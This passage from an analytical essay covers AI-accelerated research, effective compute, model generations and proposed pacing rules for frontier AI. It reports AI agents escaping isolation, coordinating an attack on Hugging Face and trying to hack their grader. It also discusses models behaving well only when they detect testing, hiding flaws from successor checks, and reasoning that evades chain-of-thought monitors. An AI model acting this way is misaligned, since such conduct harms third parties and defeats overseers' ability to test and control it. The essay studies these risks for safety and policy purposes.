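| Productivity, as staff see it | about 12 | informal polls |
| Merged code per day | 8 | Anthropic's count, second quarter of 2026 |
| Labour needed to explain a doubling | 4 to 9, perhaps 10 | Cotra's calculation |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2 to 3 | Cotra's calculation |
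| Pace of capability progress | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from the AECI |
| Part of that pace due to AI | about 1.7 | METR's 80% share applied to 1.9 |

Only the AECI figure measures research output. The polls and the count of code measure inputs, and the other three rows are inferences that start from the measured doubling. Because these measures differ, one company could announce a "twelvefold speed-up" and another "1.9 times" for the same year.

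### The laboratories' own indices

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if that 26% of the work took no time at all and people did the other 74% exactly as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI doubled Anthropic's pace, most of the benefit must have come from help with work that people still lead. This fits what employees told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and much less by making contributions of its own. METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

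OpenAI measures itself by the research work its systems can do. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

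Converting either company's index into a progress multiplier requires further assumptions, and the two indexes are not comparable. Each company also chose its own measure. Outside review can help. After seeing the private data, METR said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL).

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

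If better AI speeds up research, and that in turn produces better AI, a doubling could be the first of many. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that, on a naive reading, full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors, may be less than a year away.

Diminishing returns counteract this. In the median case of AI Futures Project's newer model, they make each doubling of the multiplier take longer than the last unless computing power grows. A single measured doubling is compatible with later doublings coming either faster or slower.

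METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even if the finding is right, progress could continue for a year at double the old pace without getting any faster.

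The published estimates rise from at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's study, but they could all describe a single unchanging rate that becomes easier to see as more data arrive. They draw on different sets of models, and all three lie within METR's confidence interval. Repeating the measurement with the same method for several more model generations would better test whether the rate is rising.

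The high estimate surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If those expectations were sensible, the high estimate is a reason to take faster scenarios more seriously, but also to wait for a replication.

### How far this is from the forecast multipliers

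The multipliers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast describe algorithmic progress with training compute held fixed. The measured factor of 1.9 is not comparable because it includes the contribution of growing compute. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 is more comparable, but it measures today's pace against that of earlier years, when the problems were easier, whereas a human-only year refers to problems as hard as today's. Her tenfold increase in labour accounts for this difference, and with λ = 0.5 it gives a multiplier of about 3.2.

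By this rough estimate, algorithmic research at Anthropic now makes about three months of human-only progress each calendar month. The forecast puts this multiplier at 5 when a superhuman coder arrives, less than one doubling from today's 3. It reaches 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, about three doublings away, and 2,000 with superintelligence, more than nine doublings away. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even so, nearly all of the speedup needed to fit a century of research into one year is still in the future. The measurements so far come from people working with AI assistants, so they provide little evidence about what happens once AI does all the research.

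They also cover only capability research. The AECI tracks how well models perform tasks with checkable answers, and it would rise just as fast if developers had learned nothing about making models safe. In September 2026, while METR was still working on the study, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, so he evidently did not think the doubling had extended to safety work.

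## Does effective compute measure what safety research needs?

Forecasters use effective compute to express how far apart two AI systems are, regardless of when companies built them. Safety researchers similarly need to know how far a new system is from the ones they have already studied.

### How to calculate it

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains a model with 25 times as much compute as it used two years earlier, and its software now achieves the same result with a ninth of the compute, its effective compute has grown 225-fold.

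A company can count the operations in a training run, but it has to infer efficiency from performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to over two years.

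Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the method to text. They began with a scaling law, a formula for how well a model of a given size predicts the next word:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss is the average prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers treated better software as if it enlarged N and D by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated the percentages that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and using the enlarged values in this formula gives effective compute. Better software alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which means it nearly tripled each year.

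Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a capability score that combines many benchmarks:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

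The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the paper draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold gain in efficiency per year, and a weighted average of the lines gives 60-fold.

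### From a compute gap to years

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson uses such rates to make forecasts. He starts from the compute needed to train human-level AI with 2020 software, for which his median guess is 10³⁶ FLOP. This requirement falls as software improves, while the largest training runs grow. Human-level AI becomes possible when the largest run reaches the requirement. Spending on research drives both trends, and AI that can do part of the research accelerates them.

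The evidence for his 10,000-fold gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is also consistent with a much smaller or larger gap. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and training a model three times as large on proportionally more data takes about ten times as much compute, which suggests a small gap. But machines have taken over most of the farm work that people did in 1700 without coming close to general intelligence. AI might likewise automate a fifth of today's cognitive tasks by methods that don't help automate the rest, in which case the gap would be very large.

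If physical compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor s, the time to cross a gap G is

years = ln G ÷ ln(c × s)

In the table, G is 10,000. In one column, c is 5, slightly above the 4.1-fold yearly growth for notable models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In the other column, physical compute is fixed, as it is in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast.

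| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Years, physical compute growing 5-fold a year | Years, physical compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.6 | 2.2 |

When physical compute grows quickly, two efficiency estimates that differ twentyfold give times that differ only by a factor of two. Without that growth, the times differ by a factor of about four, so the choice of estimate matters most in a takeoff driven by software alone.

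Davidson lets the rates vary, and expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this stretch, possibly a hundredfold. He puts the chance of crossing the gap in under three years at about 50%, and in under three months at about 10%. The crossing comes before human-level AI, and so before the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, which he expects to last less than a year.

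### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The other estimates also include some of the gains from later training and are based mostly on more recent models.

MIRI measured catch-up progress, which lets later developers match an existing system with less compute, rather than frontier progress, which lets the leading developer build something more capable than any existing system. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The leader has no larger model to copy, so MIRI's figures are a better guide to how soon competitors will follow than to how fast the leader gets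 from human-level AI to superintelligence. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for a related reason.

The statistics are also fragile. MIRI's 16 and 60 come from the same data, and the weights behind the higher figure are subjective. The sixfold estimate depends on k, and across the three Llama families it ranges from no gain to 50-fold. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, that gives 2.4 years for Davidson's gap, and between 1.7 and 4 years across the 80% interval.

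A deeper problem is that the same innovation can save more compute at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at one level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. Most other innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, whatever the scale.

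In an extrapolation to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale). On this account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from using a few old ones at ever larger scale.

The measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use only part of the network for each word and differ from one another only in their compute, which grows over time. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero.

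If this is right, the two factors in effective compute are not independent, and efficiency gains would slow once physical compute stopped growing. The last column of the table would then overstate speed. However, the LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large training run in 2023, so the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI's author also suspects that better training data explains most of the progress. Developers might be able to keep improving data without larger training runs.

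### A distance that does not depend on the date

Effective compute is attractive for safety research because it measures the distance between two systems regardless of how fast developers cover it. If every company stopped improving its models for a year, a safety test that worked on the newest model in January would still work on the newest model in December. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the frontier could move as far in five weeks as it used to in a year, and a test would go out of date that much sooner.

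Effective compute also lets researchers describe how far a result has to generalize. A method that detects deception in one model and still works on a model with ten times the effective compute has passed a harder test than one that still works six months later on a nearly identical model.

The distances are hard to measure precisely, though, even between models that have already been released. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. With their average k, that corresponds to about 500 times as much effective compute. The estimate varies about thirtyfold with the choice of k, from about 190 times with the Llama 2 family's value to about 6,000 times with Llama 3.1's.

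### Equal steps, unequal surprises

Average capability rises fairly smoothly with the logarithm of compute, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that the company had been testing its models on unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model that was somewhat better at predicting text, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance how well a model would have to predict text before such abilities appeared.

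Safety researchers also care about particular abilities, such as recognising a test. A model that knows it is being tested can behave well during the test, which undermines the evidence from any test that relies on the model not knowing. One tenfold increase in effective compute might bring this ability, and the next might bring nothing comparable. Developers can therefore use effective compute to decide when to test again, but it gives them little idea of how much they will learn.

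### Gains that the measure misses

Much recent progress has come after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Reasoning models also spend more computation at run time, working through a problem before they answer. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. But the same model can be more or less capable depending on how long its operator lets it work, so no single amount of training compute describes its capability.

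In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that capabilities and risks also come from the software that connects models to tools and to one another. Two companies could run the same model and end up with very different systems.

A measure that counts only pre-training can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. A safety team that waited for a jump in pre-training would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

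Developers could widen the definition by including reinforcement learning in training compute and converting other gains into the amount of pre-training that would have the same effect. They have the data to attempt this, which outsiders mostly lack. Epoch AI found too little public information on compute used after pre-training to estimate a trend.

### New methods without a jump in compute

Safety findings can also become obsolete when developers change methods without changing effective compute. Many developers monitor reasoning models by reading their chain of thought, the intermediate steps the models write out before answering. Suppose a developer replaced such a model with one that had the same cost and benchmark results but reasoned in a form people cannot read. Effective compute would be unchanged, but this kind of monitoring would no longer work.

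Effective compute can also rise without making earlier research obsolete. Gundlach and colleagues credit a better balance between model size and training data with a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. This change left the model's design alone, so researchers who had studied earlier transformers could keep using most of what they knew. By contrast, the switch from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency perhaps eightfold at small scale, but it replaced the inner workings that anyone studying LSTMs had been trying to understand.

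This is the most serious objection for safety research because refining the calculation would not resolve it. A developer would have to record each change of method separately and check which safety results depended on the old method.

### Triggers for safety tests

Rules that count only physical compute go out of date quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about treaties that would require monitoring large training runs. With efficiency tripling each year, after three years a developer could reach the same capability with a twenty-seventh of the compute and stay below the original limit. Automated research could shorten that time.

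Anthropic tried to avoid the problem by using effective compute. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it was unclear how much scaling up would bring a significant risk of catastrophe, so it committed itself to testing models periodically. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if either of two things had happened since the last one:

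- Its performance on automated tests in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of at least four times as much effective compute.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated.

The company used calendar time for the second trigger "since we do not yet have a metric" for such gains. The policy itself thus reflected the objection about post-training.

Davidson's 10,000-fold gap contains between six and seven fourfold steps, so the first trigger would require at least six assessments however fast developers crossed it, but a faster crossing would leave less time for each. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold step takes about six months, and the two triggers roughly coincide. If the same growth happened ten times as fast, a step would take less than three weeks. Assessments would still be due at the right intervals of effective compute,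 but staff might not finish one before the next was due, and the six-month trigger would come far too late.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the two-stage assessment with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this structure. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of third-party notes on the new rules, Anthropic must publish a further discussion of risk when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. That wording can cover gains from any source, including new methods and longer run time, but it leaves more to the company's judgement than a fourfold threshold did.

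### Perplexity as a speed limit

In the same essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities, based on perplexity and other measurements. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates the proposal to 22 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen before. Its logarithm is the same loss that appears in the scaling law. OpenAI measures it on a sample of its own code, and lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures correspond to these typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the token that actually comes next:

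| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that produced the mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Perplexity captures much of what effective compute measures, since it improves whether a developer uses more computers or better software. It also avoids the difficult conversion, which requires choosing a reference year and estimating k. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the current acceleration.

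Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft has done it, with OpenAI's permission, by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same code. It reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But these two companies use the same tokens, and most others would need a different unit, such as the information needed to predict each byte of text.

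OpenAI also acknowledges that perplexity does not capture chain-of-thought reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach. Without knowing this floor, it is hard to say how much effective compute a step represents. For example, the part of the loss above the floor might shrink in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.1, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers on other text. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would then take about three times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, and about 40 times as much if it were 0.5.

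The proposal also sets a condition that effective compute cannot measure. Developers would stay below the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. The length of the wait would then depend on how quickly safety research progressed. But the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times reports, citing Reuters.

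## What can be learned only from the next model?

A model cannot show a failure that it is too weak to commit. For example, an AI can cheat by breaking into the program that grades its work only if it recognises that something is grading it, finds out where that program runs and knows how to get in. Researchers will not see this cheating in a model without these skills, however long they study it, and its absence is little evidence of how a more skilled successor will behave. This is the main reason to measure the interval in model generations, since extra time with an old model cannot replace the evidence from a new one.

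### Failures that need a capable model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses this argument to explain why a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

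His main example is the incident of July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader. Someone in 2023 could have imagined this behavior, but had no system in which to measure how often it happens or test a remedy.

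In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of the time, was responsible for 17 of them. But all 19 actions came from 10 runs, and comparing the models means little without knowing how many runs each one had.

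The argument is convenient for a company that sells new models. Amodei made it long before he called for a slowdown. In a 2024 interview for TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he called the dangers of AI "an empirical question" and argued that Anthropic could answer it only by building and studying powerful systems. But if today's models are, in his metaphor, an almost endless gold mine, researchers do not yet need the next one. The comparison with bacteria justifies moving on from a model only when researchers have little left to learn from it. An extra generation helps researchers learn about safety only if they have time to examine it.

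### What researchers can work out in advance

Critics of a pause in AI development often point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments with simple learning systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the leading theoretical group, later conceded that its research had failed. Opponents of a pause argue that a long one would bring back those conditions, and that plausible but false ideas would become entrenched because no experiment could refute them.

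The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field was tiny and much of its theory concerned a kind of AI quite unlike language models. Its poor results may be due more to its size and its choice of research than to the lack of capable models. Some of the early work has lasted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote, described AI systems that earn their reward by gaming the measure instead of doing the task. Ten years later, the agents at OpenAI targeted their grader. In 2017 a group that included Amodei trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Developers later used the same technique to turn language models into chatbots.

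Conceptual work does not have to wait for a new model. Researchers can define what it would mean for an AI to be honest, look for holes in an argument that a system is safe, or design a test for an ability that no model has yet. Some of this work takes years however many people do it, and for that work calendar time is the better measure.

Both cases also show, however, that researchers can't work everything out in advance. The 2016 paper predicted the type of failure, but not that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organise it among themselves on a message board. Nobody could know that training on human judgements would work for chatbots until someone tried it on language models. Researchers learn most from a new model when they have prepared for it, because they know what to look for and have a rival explanation ready. If six models came in quick succession, with no time for such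 preparation, researchers could end up with many observations that nobody knows how to interpret.

### Each model helps to align the next

Generations also matter because people can use a model they have tested well to check its more capable successor. The tested model can read far more of the successor's output than people can, search for inputs that make it misbehave, and grade its answers during training. This works best when the successor is only slightly more capable, since a much weaker checker will miss things. Once people trust the successor, they can use it to check the next model, and so on up to systems they could never have checked directly.

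Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes how, in theory, each generation of AI could design a more capable successor in a compounding loop. Flaws could also spread from one generation to the next, because a model with a hidden flaw may fail to notice the same flaw in its successor, or may conceal it.

Suppose that at each handover there is a probability p that the new model has a serious flaw which everyone misses. If the handovers are independent and nobody ever repairs a flaw, the probability of at least one such failure in n handovers is

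1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of failure per handover | 3 handovers | 10 handovers | 30 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |

Even a 1% risk per handover adds up to about a one-in-four risk over 30 handovers. Taken at face value, the table suggests that an interval with many generations is more dangerous than one with few, but the argument from new evidence implies the opposite.

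But the rows hold the risk per handover fixed, and it should depend on the size of the step. If thirty handovers cover the same distance as three, each step is a tenth of the size. If the risk per handover shrinks in proportion, from 10% to 1%, the total risk is 27% with three handovers and 26% with thirty. If it shrinks with the square of the step, from 10% to 0.1%, the total falls from 27% to 3%. So small steps are safer only if the risk per handover falls faster than the size of the step. That is plausible, because a checker is probably reliable across a small gap and unreliable across a large one, but nobody has measured it.

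The risks of successive handovers are not independent. If developers rely on one method of oversight that either works at every level or fails at the first, thirty handovers are hardly riskier than one. Dependence can also increase the risk, because one flawed model makes it more likely that the next flaw goes undetected.

### When checks break the arithmetic

The formula treats every failure as permanent, but a good check lets the developer catch some flawed models and replace them. Suppose 5% of new models have a serious flaw, and a separate examination catches 80% of the flawed ones. If the developer discards any model that fails and trains another, about 1% of the models that pass are flawed, and the risk over 30 handovers drops from 79% to 27%.

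Repairing flaws after the fact helps more. If auditors of the sixth model find a flaw that began with the fourth, and the developer goes back to the third, the mistake has delayed the chain but not ruined it. The total risk then depends mostly on whether someone finds each flaw before it does irreversible harm, and much less on the number of handovers.

This works only if the examination does not depend on the chain it is meant to test. A predecessor that shares the flaw can't be relied on to detect it, so at least some of the evidence has to come from people, from older models they trust for independent reasons, or from direct inspection of the new model's internals. The developer must also be willing to discard an expensive model, and the flawed model must not be able to prevent this. If the developer keeps retraining until a model passes the same examination, eventually one will pass because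 the examination doesn't detect its flaw, and the 80% would then be too optimistic.

Each check takes time as well. A chain of thirty handovers in six months leaves six days for each.

### Continuity in inputs, not in time

If capability leapt from one level to another, there might be no intermediate models to learn from. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its plan for making advanced AI safe on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capability makes no large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. Developers can then test their safety methods repeatedly as models improve, and discover mistaken assumptions before these become catastrophic.

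The assumption does not extend to calendar time. If AI makes inputs grow ten times as fast, developers can still build the same intermediate models, but researchers have only a tenth as long with each.

Continuity also means that intermediate models are possible, but developers may not build them. A company that raises its inputs a hundredfold between one training run and the next will see a large jump in capability, even though capability rises smoothly with inputs. The assumption covers only general capability, so particular skills can still arrive abruptly, as OpenAI found with its results in mathematics. It would also be of little use if superintelligence comes from a new kind of AI that needs little further research once it is useful, as Byrnes expects, because a small input would then produce an enormous change.

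### How large is a generation?

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are one step apart by name. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, through twelve successive record-setting models from various companies. A new record came every two or three months, by about two points on average. If GPT-5 represents about 500 times as much effective compute as GPT-4, a rule that triggers a test at every fourfold increase would have divided the same period into four or five steps.

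Model names do not mark steps of equal size. Epoch AI's index rose by 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, compared with 24 for the previous step. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four frontier models under the single name Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November 2026, though hardly anyone would call them four generations.

Record-setting models are a better unit than names, but they still have drawbacks for safety research. A model can set a record by half a point and behave almost exactly like its predecessor. The twelve records also came from several companies, and a team at one company could not examine its rivals' models as closely as its own, so each team had fewer than twelve opportunities to learn.

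Release dates are also a poor guide to when people start learning from a model. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos from February 2026, but the company held it back until June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post that cites Amodei. In November, Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one (published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Company staff may therefore be studying a model that independent researchers have never seen, or using it to build another. The company could count five generations in an interval when outsiders, who see only the released models, count two.

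Continuous training makes a model generation even harder to define. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and keep adjusting it afterwards. If a company replaced its internal research model with a slightly better version every week, it would have 52 versions in a year and no obvious point at which a new generation began. Even if no single version looked new, the changes could add up to something no test had covered.

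The natural unit for learning about safety would be a step in AI development large enough that new failures might appear and old safety methods might stop working. No index measures this directly. A fixed number of points on a capability index is a workable substitute, as long as researchers also run extra tests whenever a model gains a dangerous skill or developers change their methods.

### A fixed wait for each new model

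In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes a speed limit that combines model generations with calendar time. Developers would have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The speed limit is one of five principles for legislation, and is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", where models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

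The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the relevant passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The legal minimum would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each model that advances the frontier. Reuters reports both figures, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026, Axios) also gives the 14 days. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, safety and security, and the law would probably have narrow exceptions for it, according to the summary in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air column that otherwise attacks the plan.

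The rule sets a minimum number of days per generation however fast research becomes, so it has the most effect when progress is fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If capability research stops during the wait, a 14-day wait makes a six-month generation 8% longer and a 60-day wait makes it a third longer. On the same assumption, the 14-day wait doubles a generation that AI has cut to two weeks, and the 60-day wait makes it more than five times as long. If every model has to help build the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year with the 14-day wait and six with the 60-day wait.

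It also delays the handover from each model to the next, so people can examine a new model before it has any influence on its successor. A flaw they find during the delay has not yet spread. Because safety work is exempt, the newest model can help with that examination. For two weeks, or two to three months under the proposed law, the company's most capable AI may work on safety but not on capabilities.

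### Research during the wait

Capability research does not in fact stop during the wait, because the company can carry on with the previous model. Suppose that the new model would let the company do research r times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days the company completes w days of research at the old speed, which the new model would have completed in w ÷ r days. The time lost is

delay = w × (1 − 1/r)

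A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would have doubled the speed of research, and by only 12 days if it would have increased that speed by 25%.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to calculate the total delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, the 60-day wait delays ASI by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. Häggström had made a rougher calculation for the 14-day wait. He supposed that AI would take six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that research would halt completely during each wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate.

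In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed waits are much too short to provide that. In Gould and Bostock's results, each additional day of waiting between 14 and 60 days delays superintelligence by about 1.9 days. If that rate held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months for every model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that even a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter.

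These criticisms concern how long the rule delays superintelligence, but the rule looks somewhat better if the aim is to learn from each model. Over six generations, a 60-day wait for each model gives safety researchers 360 days in which they may use the newest model and capability researchers may not. That could help them more than four extra months at the end, when AI is advancing fastest and each model is soon out of date.

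However, a fixed number of days covers more progress as research speeds up. With a progress multiplier of 250, a company makes as much progress in 14 days as humans alone would make in almost ten years, so it could advance a great deal using the old model while its staff were still examining the new one.

### The size of the step and the end of the wait

A company has to wait once for each model, whether that model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last. By the formula above, with a 60-day wait, a company loses 30 days if it doubles research speed in one step and 37 days if it does so in three equal steps, so the rule gives it a slight incentive to take the single large step. But the three steps give safety researchers 180 days with successive models instead of 60, and each model helps to check a successor that is closer to it in capability. The smaller steps would be well worth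 the extra week for safety, but the rule doesn't require anyone to take them.

The legal version might push developers the other way, because it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and a company could try to keep each improvement just below that threshold. The total delay would also depend on how the agency counted models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a 60-day rule would have added 60 days of waiting if the agency had used OpenAI's version numbers, and about two years if it had applied the rule to each of the twelve record-setting models.

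Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports another of the five principles, which addresses part of this problem. An agency would set capability thresholds, and companies would have to meet safety requirements before advancing further. Thresholds set close together would limit the size of each step. Anthropic's 14-day experiment has no comparable limit.

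The wait also ends on a set date, whatever researchers have found by then. Two weeks may be plenty for a model that resembles its predecessor but far too short for one with a new kind of flaw. Anthropic was more flexible about when to start pretraining its next model. It delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. The length of the delay therefore depends, at least in principle, on what the staff have achieved.

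Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can verify neither measure. They never saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic decides both when it is satisfied and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14 days. Deciding what counts as safety work is hard even for an honest company. Training on human judgements, for example, began as alignment research but also made language models far more useful. In the autumn, METR began to provide independent evaluators inside the company. They could check which jobs ran on the new model, but they would still have to judge borderline cases.

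AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The definition does not refer to individual models, so a company could not get around such a limit by renaming its models, merging two steps into one or training continuously. Faster research with the old model would not bring the permitted date forward either. But regulators would need a measure of capability good enough to tell when a model had exceeded the specified level, and they could still leave researchers with only one model to study between one permitted level and the next.

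## Which safety work takes calendar time however many researchers there are?

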